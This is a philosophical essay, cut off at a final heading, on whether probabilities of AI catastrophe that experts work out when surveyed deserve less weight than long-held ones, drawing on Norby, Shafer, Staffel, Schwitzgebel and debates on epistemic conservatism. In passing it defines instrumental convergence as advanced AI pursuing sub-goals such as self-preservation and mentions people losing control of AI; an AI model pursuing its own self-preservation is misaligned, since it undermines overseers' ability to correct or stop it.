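# Whether probabilities formed at the moment of asking deserve less weight

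## What it means to form a probability on request, and to give it less weight

Journalists, pollsters and officials often ask people who work on artificial intelligence how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some already have a figure, while others work one out on the spot, sometimes by multiplying the chances of several steps. It is an open question whether a probability formed this way is worse than one the person already had, or whether working it out is simply how people form such beliefs.

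Suppose one AI researcher settled some years ago on a 20% probability of human extinction from AI, and has since repeated the figure in talks and defended it against colleagues. Another, who builds image-recognition software, had never put a number on it until a questionnaire arrived by email. She thought for a minute and typed 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of this kind, which 2,778 AI researchers answered in the autumn of 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that one version of that survey's extinction question received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A plain mean or median would give both researchers' answers equal weight, but perhaps a number formed in a minute should count for less than one defended for years.

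### The terms

A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. *Elicitation* means asking a person for a probability and recording the answer. A *standing credence* is one the person had before being asked, and a *credence formed on request* is one the person forms only when answering.

*P(doom)* is the informal name for someone's probability of AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites values from effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). These figures are harder to compare than they look because people attach them to different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio as giving 20% to AI turning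 out "catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as giving 10–25% to something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither remark, as quoted, mentions extinction or sets a date.

Nobody has counted how many experts resemble the image-recognition researcher, but Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives a hint. It found that 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or had heard only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. For the problem of AI alignment itself, the share was 33%. A person can have a settled view of the danger without knowing these terms, and only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. Still, it would be surprising if most of the third who were unfamiliar with alignment had formed a considered p(doom)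 before being asked.

Philosophers call a belief "standing" when a person holds it without currently thinking about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind, but he goes on believing it in between. People also seem to believe things they have never considered. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States, which you would have agreed to at any time if asked. Philosophers call this *tacit* belief. Perhaps people tacitly believe whatever they can quickly derive from their other beliefs. But quickness comes in degrees, so no sharp line separates what people tacitly believe from what they could work out but have not.

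The line between forming and reporting is also blurred for credences. A researcher who has long thought catastrophe unlikely but worth worrying about, and who answers "10%" almost at once, has probably just put a number to a confidence she already had. If she needs an afternoon with a spreadsheet to answer, she is probably doing more than reporting an existing confidence. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, proposes testing this by asking people how confident they are of various things, and then whether they formed that confidence just now or found it by introspection. She also notes that when someone cannot report any level of confidence, it is hard to tell whether they have no credence or have one they cannot introspect.

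*Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter on measuring what people value, describes an "article of faith" among researchers that people already have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questions are a neutral tool for measuring them. Anyone who treats an expert's survey answer as a report of what the expert thought beforehand makes the same assumption about probabilities.

### Old or new, reasoned or unreasoned

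People who distrust figures made up on the spot tend to run two distinctions together. A credence may be old or new, depending on when the person arrived at it. It may also be reasoned or unreasoned, depending on whether the person worked through considerations that bear on the question. All four combinations occur:

- **Old and unreasoned.** A man heard "ten percent" at a conference dinner years ago, liked the sound of it, and has said it ever since. It is a slogan.
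- **Old and reasoned.** A woman spent most of a year on the arguments, wrote down her reasons, and still holds the figure she ended with.
- **New and unreasoned.** A survey respondent types 5% because it sounds small but respectable.
- **New and reasoned.** Someone who never had a figure sits down today, lists the ways things could go, looks up the evidence for each, and calculates.

Some professions routinely produce careful new estimates. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan (2019) describes a one-day workshop he ran in July 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. Five experts had to estimate how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice run and a dossier of evidence, and turned to the quantity itself at 14:15. Each expert wrote down private judgments, then the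 group argued over the differences and agreed on a joint judgment. The resulting figures were only hours old, but far more thought had gone into them than into the conference-dinner slogan. O'Hagan's general advice for serious decisions is to slow down and think, and it doesn't include any requirement about how long someone should have held the answer.

Someone who prefers old probabilities because "more thought has gone into them" prefers reasoned ones and treats age as a sign of reasoning, which may be fair. But comparing the woman's estimate from a year of study with the respondent's one-minute guess cannot show whether age itself matters, because the two differ in both age and reasoning. Testing whether it does would require comparing old and new probabilities with similar amounts of reasoning behind them.

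Forming a probability on request is different from *decomposition*, which means estimating a quantity or probability by estimating its parts and combining them by arithmetic. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to AI surpassing humans this century, 0.3 to its then having aims that conflict with ours, and 0.25 to people then failing to stop it. Each number after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.06, or 6%. A *Fermi estimate* is a quick decomposition with rough guesses for the parts, while a *direct estimate* is a single overall judgment made without splitting the question up. The complaints that a number was "made up on the spot" and "multiplied together" can sound the same because people with no figure often get one by decomposition. But a person may keep using a figure they calculated by multiplication a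 decade ago, and the respondent who typed 5% did so without splitting the question into parts.

### Three things "less weight" can mean

Giving a probability less weight most literally means giving it a smaller coefficient in an average. Statisticians use the term *pooling* for combining several people's probabilities into one figure. An equal-weight average of the two researchers' answers, 20% and 5%, is 12.5%. If the pollster gives the newly formed 5% half the weight of the other, the average is (2 × 20 + 5) / 3 = 15%. Unequal weights are common in some fields. In a method that O'Hagan describes, named after Roger Cooke, the organisers also ask the experts questions whose answers the organisers already know, and give more weight to experts who do well on them. The weights don't depend on whether an expert's opinion is old or new.

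"Less weight" can also mean that the figure is weaker evidence for a third party who hears it. O'Hagan wants elicitors to keep full records so that recipients can judge how far to adopt the result. That depends partly on what the recipient already knows. An official who knows nothing about AI might reasonably change his estimate a lot on hearing an expert's 6%, but a colleague who has already worked through the same three steps and sources should hardly change his, however good the calculation, because he learns nothing new from it.

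Finally, the phrase can mean that the person herself is less ready to stand by the figure and act on it. In a passage that Jackson quotes, Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, described the degree of a belief, admittedly "vaguely", as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". On that description, being less ready to act on a belief largely amounts to believing it less. But people can hesitate to act on a belief without believing it any less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of a climber who believes that a ladder is stable but still checks it before going up, because so much depends on it. Similarly, someone can think 6% is the best available figure and still refuse to rest a large decision on it before checking the steps behind it.

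Kestin and Soares have some data on this last kind of weight. They surveyed the audience of a Harvard event in March 2026 before and after Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. They asked for a probability and for confidence in that probability, on a five-point scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view". Of the 15 attendees with little prior familiarity, 60% gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none went up and two went down. The newcomers' probabilities look easier to shift, though ten experts is a very small sample and some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Nothing in the results suggests that the newcomers' probabilities were worse to begin with. Before the talk, familiarity had no significant relation to the probabilities people gave. The newcomers' confidence also rose by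 0.8 of a point, more than anyone else's, even though most had just raised their probabilities.

A pollster who wants to halve the weight of a respondent's answer because she might well change her mind tomorrow also needs an argument that easily changed opinions are less accurate.

### Persistent error and occasion noise

Anyone making such an argument has to specify which kind of inaccuracy they mean. *Persistent error* is the part of a person's error that would recur however often someone asked. *Occasion noise* is the part that changes from one asking to the next without new evidence. Social Science Space's *Daniel Kahneman on Noise* (2021) illustrates noise with a fingerprint analyst who has only the print to go on and calls it a match on one day and inconclusive on another. A change of mind caused by extra information is not occasion noise, so the Harvard newcomers, who had just heard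 new arguments, are not an example of it.

Suppose a researcher answers the same question on four days, forgetting her earlier answers each time, and says 4%, 12%, 6% and 10%, when the evidence really supports 3%. Her average is 8%, so her bias, or persistent error, is 5 percentage points. Her noise, the standard deviation of her answers, is about 3.2 points. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies Kahneman's work to cancer radiotherapy, gives the rule that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Here that is 25 + 10 = 35, which matches the average of her four squared errors. Asking her more often and averaging her answers would reduce the noise but not the bias.

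The causes of occasion noise can be trivial. *Precision in the Face of Noise* mentions fatigue and time pressure, and the order of the questions can have a similar effect. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses, in random order, for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. Few of them can have had a credence on the subject before they were asked, and the order of the questions affected the one they formed.

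Standing credences can have this problem too, although they are steadier. The man with the slogan will say "ten percent" every time, but he picked up the figure on one particular evening, and whatever was accidental about that evening has affected his answer ever since. Because he never reconsidered, occasion noise became persistent error. The accidents might have cancelled out over time, but only if he had thought the question through afresh more than once.

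### Why nobody can simply check

With weather forecasts, one could settle the matter by comparing the *calibration* of old and new credences, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. That takes many events, and a catastrophe that ends or disempowers humanity happens at most once. Suppose the question has a deadline, and it passes without a catastrophe. A researcher who said 5% gave that outcome a probability of 0.95, and one who said 20% gave it 0.80. The ratio is about 1.2 to 1, which is very slight evidence that the lower figure was better. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, at 4 to 1 for the higher figure, but there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts. And a question about "future AI advances" with no deadline, like the one in the 2023 survey, can never resolve in the optimists' favour.

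Some forecasts of what AI will be able to do can already be checked. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. A forecaster who got that wrong has learned something about her judgment of AI progress, but not much about her judgment of whether people would lose control of the resulting AI.

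Occasion noise is easier to measure because one can ask the same people again and compare their answers, without knowing the outcome. Persistent error in estimates of catastrophe remains hidden. Grace and colleagues say of judgments about AI's future in general that there are "no established methods of making them well". O'Hagan points out that even in ordinary elicitation the true values rarely become known, so studies of Cooke's weights test them on further questions with known answers rather than on the quantities of interest. The case for or against credences formed on request has to rest on argument and on evidence from questions with known answers, and how far that evidence applies to AI catastrophe is a matter of judgment.

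Whether a person really believes a figure she works out on request is a separate question from whether the figure is a worse guide to the truth. The image-recognition researcher may not really believe her 5%, and it may still be more accurate than her colleague's 20%. In *Uncertainty without all the doubt*, the philosopher Aaron Norby addresses the question of belief by rejecting what he calls the *storage hypothesis*, the view that credences are stable states that exist before the decisions and judgments they explain. If he is right, the contrast with a figure she "already had" is much weaker than it seems.

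## Philosophical arguments on whether a probability worked out on request is a belief

The storage hypothesis is weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only that people behave as if they had a stored list of propositions with a probability beside each. On this view, a person brings the same credences to every decision and changes them only when she gets new evidence or reasons her way to a new view. Norby denies both that brains contain such a list and that people behave as if they did, which is a stronger claim than denying the list alone. He thinks people form many of their credences when they need them.

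### How a credence comes about, according to Norby

His main example is a man called Lot, who has bought a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of a very large prize. If someone asks Lot whether he might win, he says it is very unlikely but possible. If someone asks whether he will be driving an expensive sports car next year, he says no, because he can't afford a new car. He doesn't think of the ticket, and he talks as if he were certain to lose. He gets no new evidence between the two answers and does no reasoning that could have changed his mind.

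Norby's explanation is that Lot's memory holds many possibilities, including winning the lottery and being unable to afford a car, with no probabilities attached. When a question comes up, he recalls a few of them, partly by chance and partly because of what he has been thinking about lately. He then divides his confidence among those few as if there were no others. If he recalls only one, he treats it as certain. The result is his credence for that occasion. The stored possibilities, which Norby calls *proto-credences*, outlast the occasion. The probability that Lot will recall a possibility is distinct from how likely he thinks it is, and it varies with the situation. He is more likely to think of winning when he is holding the ticket.

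Norby argues that most of this selection must be automatic. Before anyone can make a deliberate decision, something has to select which possibilities she will consider. If that selection always required a deliberate decision, that decision would require an earlier selection, and so on, so she could never begin.

The image-recognition researcher who typed 5% fits this account easily. Perhaps she thought of three futures and gave 35% to AI progress stalling, 60% to companies keeping their systems under control, and 5% to people losing control and dying out. Had she read about autonomous weapons that morning, she might also have thought of a ruinous war fought with AI, given it 4%, and typed 9%. Norby would say that neither figure was her real credence the day before. On his view, her degree of proto-credence is the whole set of likelihoods she might arrive at in different circumstances. Someone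 with a vague opinion of "5 to 9%" would give that range every time, whereas she would give a single figure that could change from one occasion to the next.

### How good the evidence is

Norby and Jonathan Phillips tested whether people drop unlikely possibilities from consideration. Participants learned about two kinds of invented object, such as cartoon robots, which Norby calls High and Low. Of the objects with a certain feature, 90% were High and 10% were Low. Participants then saw ten new objects with that feature, one after another, and had to say whether all ten were High, with a small prize for the right answer. The probability that all ten were High was 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so "no" was the better answer, but a significant majority said yes.

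Control conditions ruled out the explanations that participants hadn't learned the 90% figure or were bad at calculating probabilities. When participants had to think about all ten objects together, they were more likely to say that at least one was Low. Norby takes this to support his view that people who encounter the objects one at a time treat each one as certainly High.

Norby describes these results only in outline, from unpublished data, and they pose one problem for his view. If the controls worked, participants remembered the 90% figure throughout and would presumably have reported it if asked, but they didn't use it. A defender of stored credences can say that participants had the credence and neglected it. Norby's best reply is that credences are supposed to affect people's decisions systematically, and this one had no effect in a paid task that plainly called for it. In any case,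 a survey question about extinction explicitly mentions the unlikely possibility, so the respondent can hardly overlook it as Lot overlooks his ticket, though she may overlook some of the ways it could happen or fail to happen.

As further evidence, Norby notes that people often change their probability for an event when they read a more detailed description of it. He also cites Neil Stewart and colleagues, who found signs that people treat 70% and 80% as further apart if they have recently seen many probabilities between them.

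Norby doesn't claim that this settles the matter. He claims that people form credences anew "to a significant degree", which leaves room for some stability. He allows that people's judgments may be quite stable in some conditions, such as when they think in frequencies ("6 in 100") instead of probabilities, and says it would take more experiments to find out. During a 2015 symposium on his paper at The Brains Blog, the philosopher Keith Frankish wrote that he and Norby agreed that "some kind of stable implicit credence" exists. Another commenter raised the finding that people sometimes become more confident in a belief after seeing evidence against it. Norby's theory seems to predict the opposite, because the evidence should bring the alternative to mind. Norby tentatively answered that people with entrenched views process such evidence shallowly and so never treat the alternative as a real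 possibility.

Even on that answer, some opinions are hard to change. None of Norby's examples involves someone who has picked a number and defended it in public for years. Such a person can remember the number instead of working it out when asked.

### Making a probability well or badly

The statistician Glenn Shafer argues in *Constructive Probability* (1981) that constructing a probability means comparing one's evidence with a scale of examples from games of chance and choosing the closest match. On this view, someone who gives 6% to AI catastrophe judges that her evidence supports it about as strongly as knowing that a bag holds 6 red balls in 100 would support the prediction that a blind draw will be red. She needn't think that the future of AI is literally a matter of chance, or be willing to bet at those odds, for the number to mean something. Shafer was replying to critics who thought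 that degrees of belief needed a betting interpretation.

The person making the comparison might find relevant frequencies, or a causal model whose tendencies she can estimate, and use them to build an overall figure. She might also find neither, and Shafer says that nothing in the theory guarantees the comparison will succeed.

"We do not find probabilities ready-made," he wrote later, and added that the result depends on how one constructs it. An old puzzle, which Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* uses for a related point, shows how much the construction can matter. Art, Bob and Carl are in prison, and Art knows that the authorities will execute one of them and release the other two. He gives each man a probability of 1/3 of being executed. A guard who knows the answer may not tell Art his own fate, but agrees to name another prisoner who will go free, and names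 Carl. If Art just rules Carl out, his own probability of being executed rises to 1/2. But it would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob, so Art seems to have worsened his prospects merely by asking.

His mistake is to ignore how the guard came to say "Carl". If Bob is the one to die, the guard had to name Carl. If it is Art, the guard could have named either of the others. Call the probability that he would then name Carl *q*. Art's probability of dying is now

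(1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q / (1 + q).

If q is 1/2, the answer is 1/3, and Art has learned nothing about his own fate. If he has no idea how the guard chooses, he has no value for q, and Shafer thinks Art then has no good way to make this kind of argument.

People can also use different scales. In Shafer's own theory of *belief functions*, a person compares her evidence to a message that may or may not be reliable. Suppose someone's only evidence about catastrophe is an argument that she thinks has a 6% chance of being sound. Her degree of belief in catastrophe is 6%, but her degree of belief that there will be no catastrophe is 0, because an unsound argument gives her no evidence either way. The other 94% is uncommitted. On the ordinary scale, a person who says 6% also gives a 94% probability to no catastrophe. A pollster who averages the two answers is combining different quantities.

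Constructing a probability also involves reasoning about what to believe. In *Belief Assessment*, Benson, Curley and Smith (1995) examine the techniques that decision analysts use to get probabilities from experts. They distinguish forming a belief, which takes judgment and reasoning, from assessing a probability that qualifies it, which takes only judgment. They think analysts have given too little support to the reasoning.

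An expert can therefore have held a belief for years and still form the number only when asked. Dogramaci (2015), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, remarks that nobody can honestly report exact degrees of belief on most matters outside a casino, although people can say that their confidence is fairly low, very high or roughly fifty-fifty. The image-recognition researcher may have thought for years that the chance of catastrophe was fairly low, and her 5% expresses that, but 1% or 10% would have expressed it about as well. The difference between 1% and 10% matters a great deal to anyone using her answer in an average or a cost-benefit calculation, and she had no view on it until she was filling in the form.

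### The parity argument

Norby and Shafer together suggest a quick defence of probabilities formed on request, which can be called the parity argument. People form every numerical credence when they need it, and a feature that all credences share is no reason to trust one less than another. So forming a credence on request is no reason to give it less weight.

The conclusion follows, but Norby's evidence doesn't establish the claim about *every* credence. The researcher who has been saying 20% for years may simply remember the number, as he would a phone number. Norby could reply that remembering a number is not the same as having that much confidence, and that the researcher may treat catastrophe as far less likely when he plans his week. That seems right, and it means a remembered figure isn't automatically a belief either, which slightly helps the parity argument. But it doesn't show that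 he never treats catastrophe as 20% likely, or that his confidence is no steadier than a newcomer's.

Even if people do form every credence when they need it, we would still know almost nothing about whether any of these credences are good. Art could work out both 1/2 and 1/3 on the spot, and 1/2 is a blunder. The argument does show that a credence doesn't deserve more weight just because its owner already had it, unless merely holding a belief is some reason to keep it, as epistemic conservatives think. This gives a pollster a reason not to mark down every new figure, but it doesn't reassure an official who wonders whether to rely on anyone's p(doom). If people build their credences out of whatever happens to come to mind, the official has a reason to trust all of them less. Norby is closer to the official's view. He calls people "capricious creatures" and suspects that their judgments may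 not reflect anything that exists apart from the occasion.

Even if everyone forms credences in the same way, someone who has studied AI risk for years has more possibilities in memory than a newcomer, and may recall more of them when asked. If so, that is a reason to prefer her estimate, and it applies equally to an estimate she formed a minute ago on a question that was new to her. But years of rehearsing one argument could instead lead her to recall the same few possibilities every time. Norby's theory is compatible with both effects, and only evidence about actual experts could settle which is more common.

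Norby considers whether one could single out a person's "true" credence, perhaps as the one she would have if she were as reflective and careful as possible. He is inclined to say no. If that were the standard, it would favour a probability worked out over an afternoon with a spreadsheet over an offhand one that someone has been repeating for ten years, because the first was reached more carefully.

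Frankish raised a harder problem for Norby in the symposium. Some philosophers think that a person's credences are the degrees of confidence that, together with her desires, make best sense of her choices. Frankish said that looking for credences then means looking for stable attitudes, because those are what explain behaviour. On this view, the image-recognition researcher may have had a credence about catastrophe all along. It would have shown in her choice of career and her plans, and she might have misreported it when she typed 5%.

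Any credence the researcher had before she was asked is hard to discover. A homeowner who will pay at most $500 to be rid of a flood risk may think there is a 5% chance of losing $10,000 or a 1% chance of losing $50,000, and her payment is consistent with both. Some theorems derive a person's credences and desires together from a much richer set of choices. But Dogramaci reports a standing complaint that they yield a unique answer only on the assumption that the person's credences obey the laws of probability, and critics see no reason to assume that of real people. So the researcher's behaviour is unlikely to reveal her earlier credence precisely enough to correct the 5% she gave when asked.

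### Whether she believed it before anyone asked

People who distrust probabilities worked out on request may object simply that the respondent had no such belief before being asked. The philosopher Robert Audi's distinction between a dispositional belief and a mere disposition to believe helps make this precise. *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition* (Byerly, 2012) follows Audi in describing a disposition by the conditions that trigger it and the behaviour that results. A fragile glass is disposed to shatter under pressure, and a person may similarly be disposed to believe that she is seeing a black cat whenever she has the right visual experience. Until she has that experience, she need not have any belief about a cat. If she has a dispositional belief, by contrast, she already believes the thing and only has to bring it to mind.

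Already having a belief is hardest to distinguish from being ready to form one when the belief would be tacit, like the belief that Ronald McDonald was not president. For tacit belief, Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, requires that the person would quickly agree without new evidence. Gertler stays neutral on whether tacit belief is belief in the full sense. Someone sitting by a window does not meet this requirement for believing that it is raining, however quickly she would come to believe it, because she would have to look.

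By this standard, an expert who looks up evidence and then calculates a probability of 6% had at most a disposition to believe it. An expert who calculates from memory is harder to classify, because she needs no new evidence but doesn't answer quickly. In both cases, the distinction concerns what the expert believed before calculating, so it doesn't show that she lacks the belief afterwards. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain believes that it is raining, and her belief is better because it is new.

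Gareth Evans's work also supports the expert. He noted that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts about the world as you would if asked whether there will be one, rather than searching your mind for a stored opinion. Richard Moran ties this to rationality. He thinks that reporting a belief commits you to its truth, so you should be able to report it by considering the subject itself. Philosophers say that beliefs are *transparent* in this sense. If they are, an expert who responds to a survey question by thinking about AI is answering in the normal way, and the fact that she had no answer ready is a poor objection.

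Gertler agrees that Evans's procedure usually gives a true answer, but denies that it always reveals a belief the person already had. If you were asked whether your toes are wiggling and tried to wiggle them to find out, "yes" would be correct by the time you answered, even if your toes had been still when you were asked. Someone who follows Evans's procedure similarly treats the question as an invitation to form a judgment. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to establish what experts thought last year, though it needn't trouble a pollster who wants to know what experts think once they consider the matter.

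Evans's procedure also may not work for degrees of confidence. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) notes that Evans may not have meant it to apply to anything other than belief. Tang, in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, argues that attempts to extend it to degrees of confidence fail. In one of his cases, a woman knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Asked about the coin's chance of landing heads, she can say only that it is either 1 or 0. Yet her confidence in heads is a sensible 0.5, so she can't get it from the coin's chance. Similarly, a researcher might believe that facts about how hard AI is to control have already more or less settled whether there will be a catastrophe, without knowing which way, and have a credence of 20%. To reach that number she has to weigh her evidence, which is closer to Shafer's comparison than to looking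 at the world.

### Credences in the middle of reasoning

The philosopher Julia Staffel gives a better reason for distrusting some quick figures. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, she distinguishes *transitional* attitudes, which people form while they are still reasoning, from *terminal* ones, which they form when they have finished. In her example, Detective Fletcher investigates a murder for which the killer has tried to frame a man named Fred. At first Fletcher is 90% confident that Fred did it. She then goes over the same evidence more carefully, notices that some of it doesn't fit, and ends at 2%. Staffel thinks the 90% was a reasonable reaction at that stage, but only a step towards a conclusion.

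People don't like to assert or act on credences of this kind and would rather say "I can't tell yet", but they use them when they have to. In Staffel's example, a logic student named Una is 80% sure that a formula is a tautology (true whatever the facts). She wants to check it with a proof, but she runs out of time and writes down her answer unchecked.

A questionnaire can put an expert in Una's position. An expert who answers 5% with half the considerations still unexamined has good reason not to rely on that figure much. She can expect it to change if she keeps thinking, but she can't predict in which direction, because if she could, she would have changed it already. Others who hear the figure also have reason to be wary of it, and to ask her again later if they can wait.

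But a credence's age doesn't determine whether it is transitional. Staffel suggests, as a preliminary answer, that a person has finished reasoning when she has completed whatever procedure she was using to weigh the evidence. A less careful student who never checks her work would hold Una's 80% as a final answer. Similarly, a survey respondent whose whole procedure is a minute's thought has finished when the minute is up. Finishing doesn't make her figure more accurate, since the careless student's final 80% rests on the same work as Una's transitional one. Staffel classes her own credence that 997 is the largest prime below 1,000 as transitional because she regards the question as open, even though she isn't working on it. If the man who has been saying "ten percent" since a conference dinner years ago also thinks his question is open, his figure is still transitional.

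Some philosophers might object that Fletcher acquires new evidence by reasoning, in which case her 90% was the right conclusion from the evidence she had at first. Staffel finds this strange, because Fletcher would naturally say that the evidence had never really pointed to Fred and that she had been slow to see it. If the expert who calculates 6% from memory gained new evidence by calculating, she would clearly fail Gertler's condition for having believed that figure all along. On Staffel's view, the only doubt is whether she was quick enough. In *Unfinished Business* (2025), Staffel has since developed the idea that transitional attitudes have their own standards of rationality.

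### Whether she uses the figure afterwards

An expert's behavior after the survey is probably a better guide to whether she believes her figure than her thoughts before it. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people whose actions and reactions don't match their sincere judgments. Stoic arguments have convinced Kaipeng that death is not bad, and he says so every time he considers it, yet he trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month, but he drives towards it the next day and again the day after. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that such people believe what they profess or that they don't, because believing something takes a cluster of dispositions and they have only some of them.

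Kaipeng has reached his judgment many times, so the problem can affect old opinions as well as new ones. A researcher who has argued for a probability of 20% in a dozen talks could have it too.

Schwitzgebel quotes Gilbert Ryle on believing that the ice is dangerously thin. The believer will say that it is thin and draw conclusions from that, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other people. This suggests testing whether a probability has become someone's belief by checking whether, later, when nobody is asking for it, it guides her inferences, bets and plans and affects what surprises her.

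The expert multiplied 0.8, 0.3 and 0.25 to get 6%. If she decides that people are twice as likely to fail to stop a hostile AI as she had assumed, the 0.25 becomes 0.5, and she should now say 12%. She should also notice a conflict if she agrees a week later that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand.

Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, but she can bet on the steps. She gave a probability of 0.8 to AI surpassing humans this century, so, ignoring the wait for the payout, she should think $60 a good price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. Declining to bet would prove little, because many people dislike gambling and, if Shafer is right, her number has a meaning without any betting. Choices that go against people's own numbers are stronger evidence. Norby describes an experiment in which Joseph Redden and Shane Frederick offered people a choice between $50 if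 a die came up even and $50 if it came up 1, 4 or 6. Most people put both chances at 50%, but even they tended to prefer the bet on an even number and to rate it as more likely to win.

Plans are evidence of whether an expert believes her figure only if the figure ought to change them. An expert who says 6% can consistently pay into a pension, because she will probably live to need it. A better test is a precaution that costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 100. If cost is all that matters, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 2%, so someone who believes 6% should favour it and someone who believes 1% should oppose it.

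Surprise is useful because it is harder to control. Our expert gave a probability of 0.3 to advanced AI having aims that conflict with ours. If it turns out to have them, she may well be frightened, but she should be less surprised than a colleague who said 0.01.

The test has to allow for people who have a belief but also a reason not to act on it. Schwitzgebel mentions a skater who knows the ice is thin and gives no warning because he would enjoy watching the others fall in. Many people will also get mixed results, like the participants in Norby's experiment, who had learned that 10% of the objects were Low but answered as if none were. Schwitzgebel would say that such people are in between believing and not believing. An expert could pass within a month of first working out her 6%, while the man with his "ten percent" could fail after a decade. If she passes, the pollster has recorded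 a belief she holds, though it may be wrong. To find out whether she passes, he would have to come back some weeks after the survey and ask her about related matters without reminding her of the number.

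## Philosophical arguments on whether a longer-held belief deserves more trust

Suppose the pollster does come back, and satisfies himself that the researcher who has been saying 20% for years really believes it. He still has to decide whether the years count in its favour. Philosophers have long argued about a neighbouring question, which is whether already believing something gives a person any reason to go on believing it. *Epistemic conservatism* is the view that it does. (The name has nothing to do with politics.)

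### Reasons to keep what one already believes

In *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, Christensen (2000) gives the example of his belief that India has more people than the United States. He can't remember why he believes it, though he may have heard it from his mother, read it in a newspaper or learned it at school. People have forgotten their evidence for much of what they know, and if they had to drop all of it, they would have very little left. The philosopher Gilbert Harman used such cases to argue that a person may keep a belief unless she has a special reason to give it up.

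Other conservatives have added conditions. William Lycan starts from beliefs that arise spontaneously from perception or memory, and accepts them because they seem true. To keep out superstition, he also requires that they fit what the person has already justified, and that she can explain how she came by them in a way that makes the process look reliable. Kevin McCain lets a belief stand until the person has better reasons for its opposite, or until the reasons are equal and the opposite fits her other beliefs at least as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* objects, it seems rightly, that all the justification in these versions comes from reliability, evidence and coherence rather than from merely holding the belief.

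Christensen argues against conservatism, the view that already holding a belief is some reason to keep it. He imagines meeting a fish expert at a party while carrying a device that scans both their brains, finds one question about fish on which they disagree, and replaces his belief with hers. He should plainly use the device, even though he has no reason to doubt any particular belief of his. If she knew less about fish than he did, he should leave it off. If she were exactly as reliable as he is, he thinks that using it would make no difference to him as someone who wants accurate beliefs. Conservatism implies that it should make some difference, because one of the two beliefs is already his.

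He concludes that people should not favour an opinion because it is their own, and calls this the Principle of Epistemic Impartiality. He is right to keep his belief about India because his schooling and conversations would probably have corrected a mistake. He has no such grounds in another of his cases, where he decides on a whim that his unborn child is a girl.

McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, defends the conservatives. He argues that switching on the device is an action, like asking the expert a question. It can make sense to ask her about fish even though you are right, for now, to believe what you do about them. He also argues that conservatives need not favor themselves, because they can hold that anyone's belief deserves a presumption that its owner formed and maintained it properly.

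### Whether an outsider should care

Some reasons for keeping a belief matter only to the person who has it. Lycan defends conservatism partly on the grounds that changing one's mind takes time and effort. That may excuse the researcher from reopening the question of AI catastrophe every week. But the pollster doesn't have to make that effort, and it has no bearing on whether 20% is accurate. Christensen adds that if practical benefits of this kind could justify a belief, so could the benefits of optimism or of an inflated opinion of oneself.

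A person can have good reason to keep a belief that others have no reason to trust, as one of McGrath's examples shows. A father hears from his six-year-old son that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, believes it, and forgets where he heard it. The claim is false, but he now has no more reason to drop it than to drop his other beliefs about ancient history, so McGrath thinks he is rational to keep it. If a visitor had overheard the conversation and remembered it, she would be foolish to give the father's belief any weight, however reasonable he is to hold it.

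The general presumption in favour of beliefs extends to outsiders, but it doesn't favour older beliefs. If the image-recognition researcher believed her 5% estimate once she had settled on it, the presumption applied from that moment. Harman, Lycan and McCain don't give a belief more weight for each further year it is held. A pollster who accepts the presumption would have some reason to trust both researchers but, so far, no reason to trust one more than the other.

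Someone who knows the reasons for a belief can sometimes ignore the belief itself. In one of McGrath's examples, a friend explains that there are plenty of worms and insects about in summer, so she confidently expects few birds at a feeder. Once you have heard her reasons, her conclusion adds nothing unless she is a better judge of such evidence than you are. Likewise, once a researcher has published her whole argument for a probability of 20%, the fact that she has believed it for years adds little. McGrath thinks the same applies to a person's own beliefs, so his conservatism matters mainly when people have forgotten their evidence.

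### The view that only the present counts

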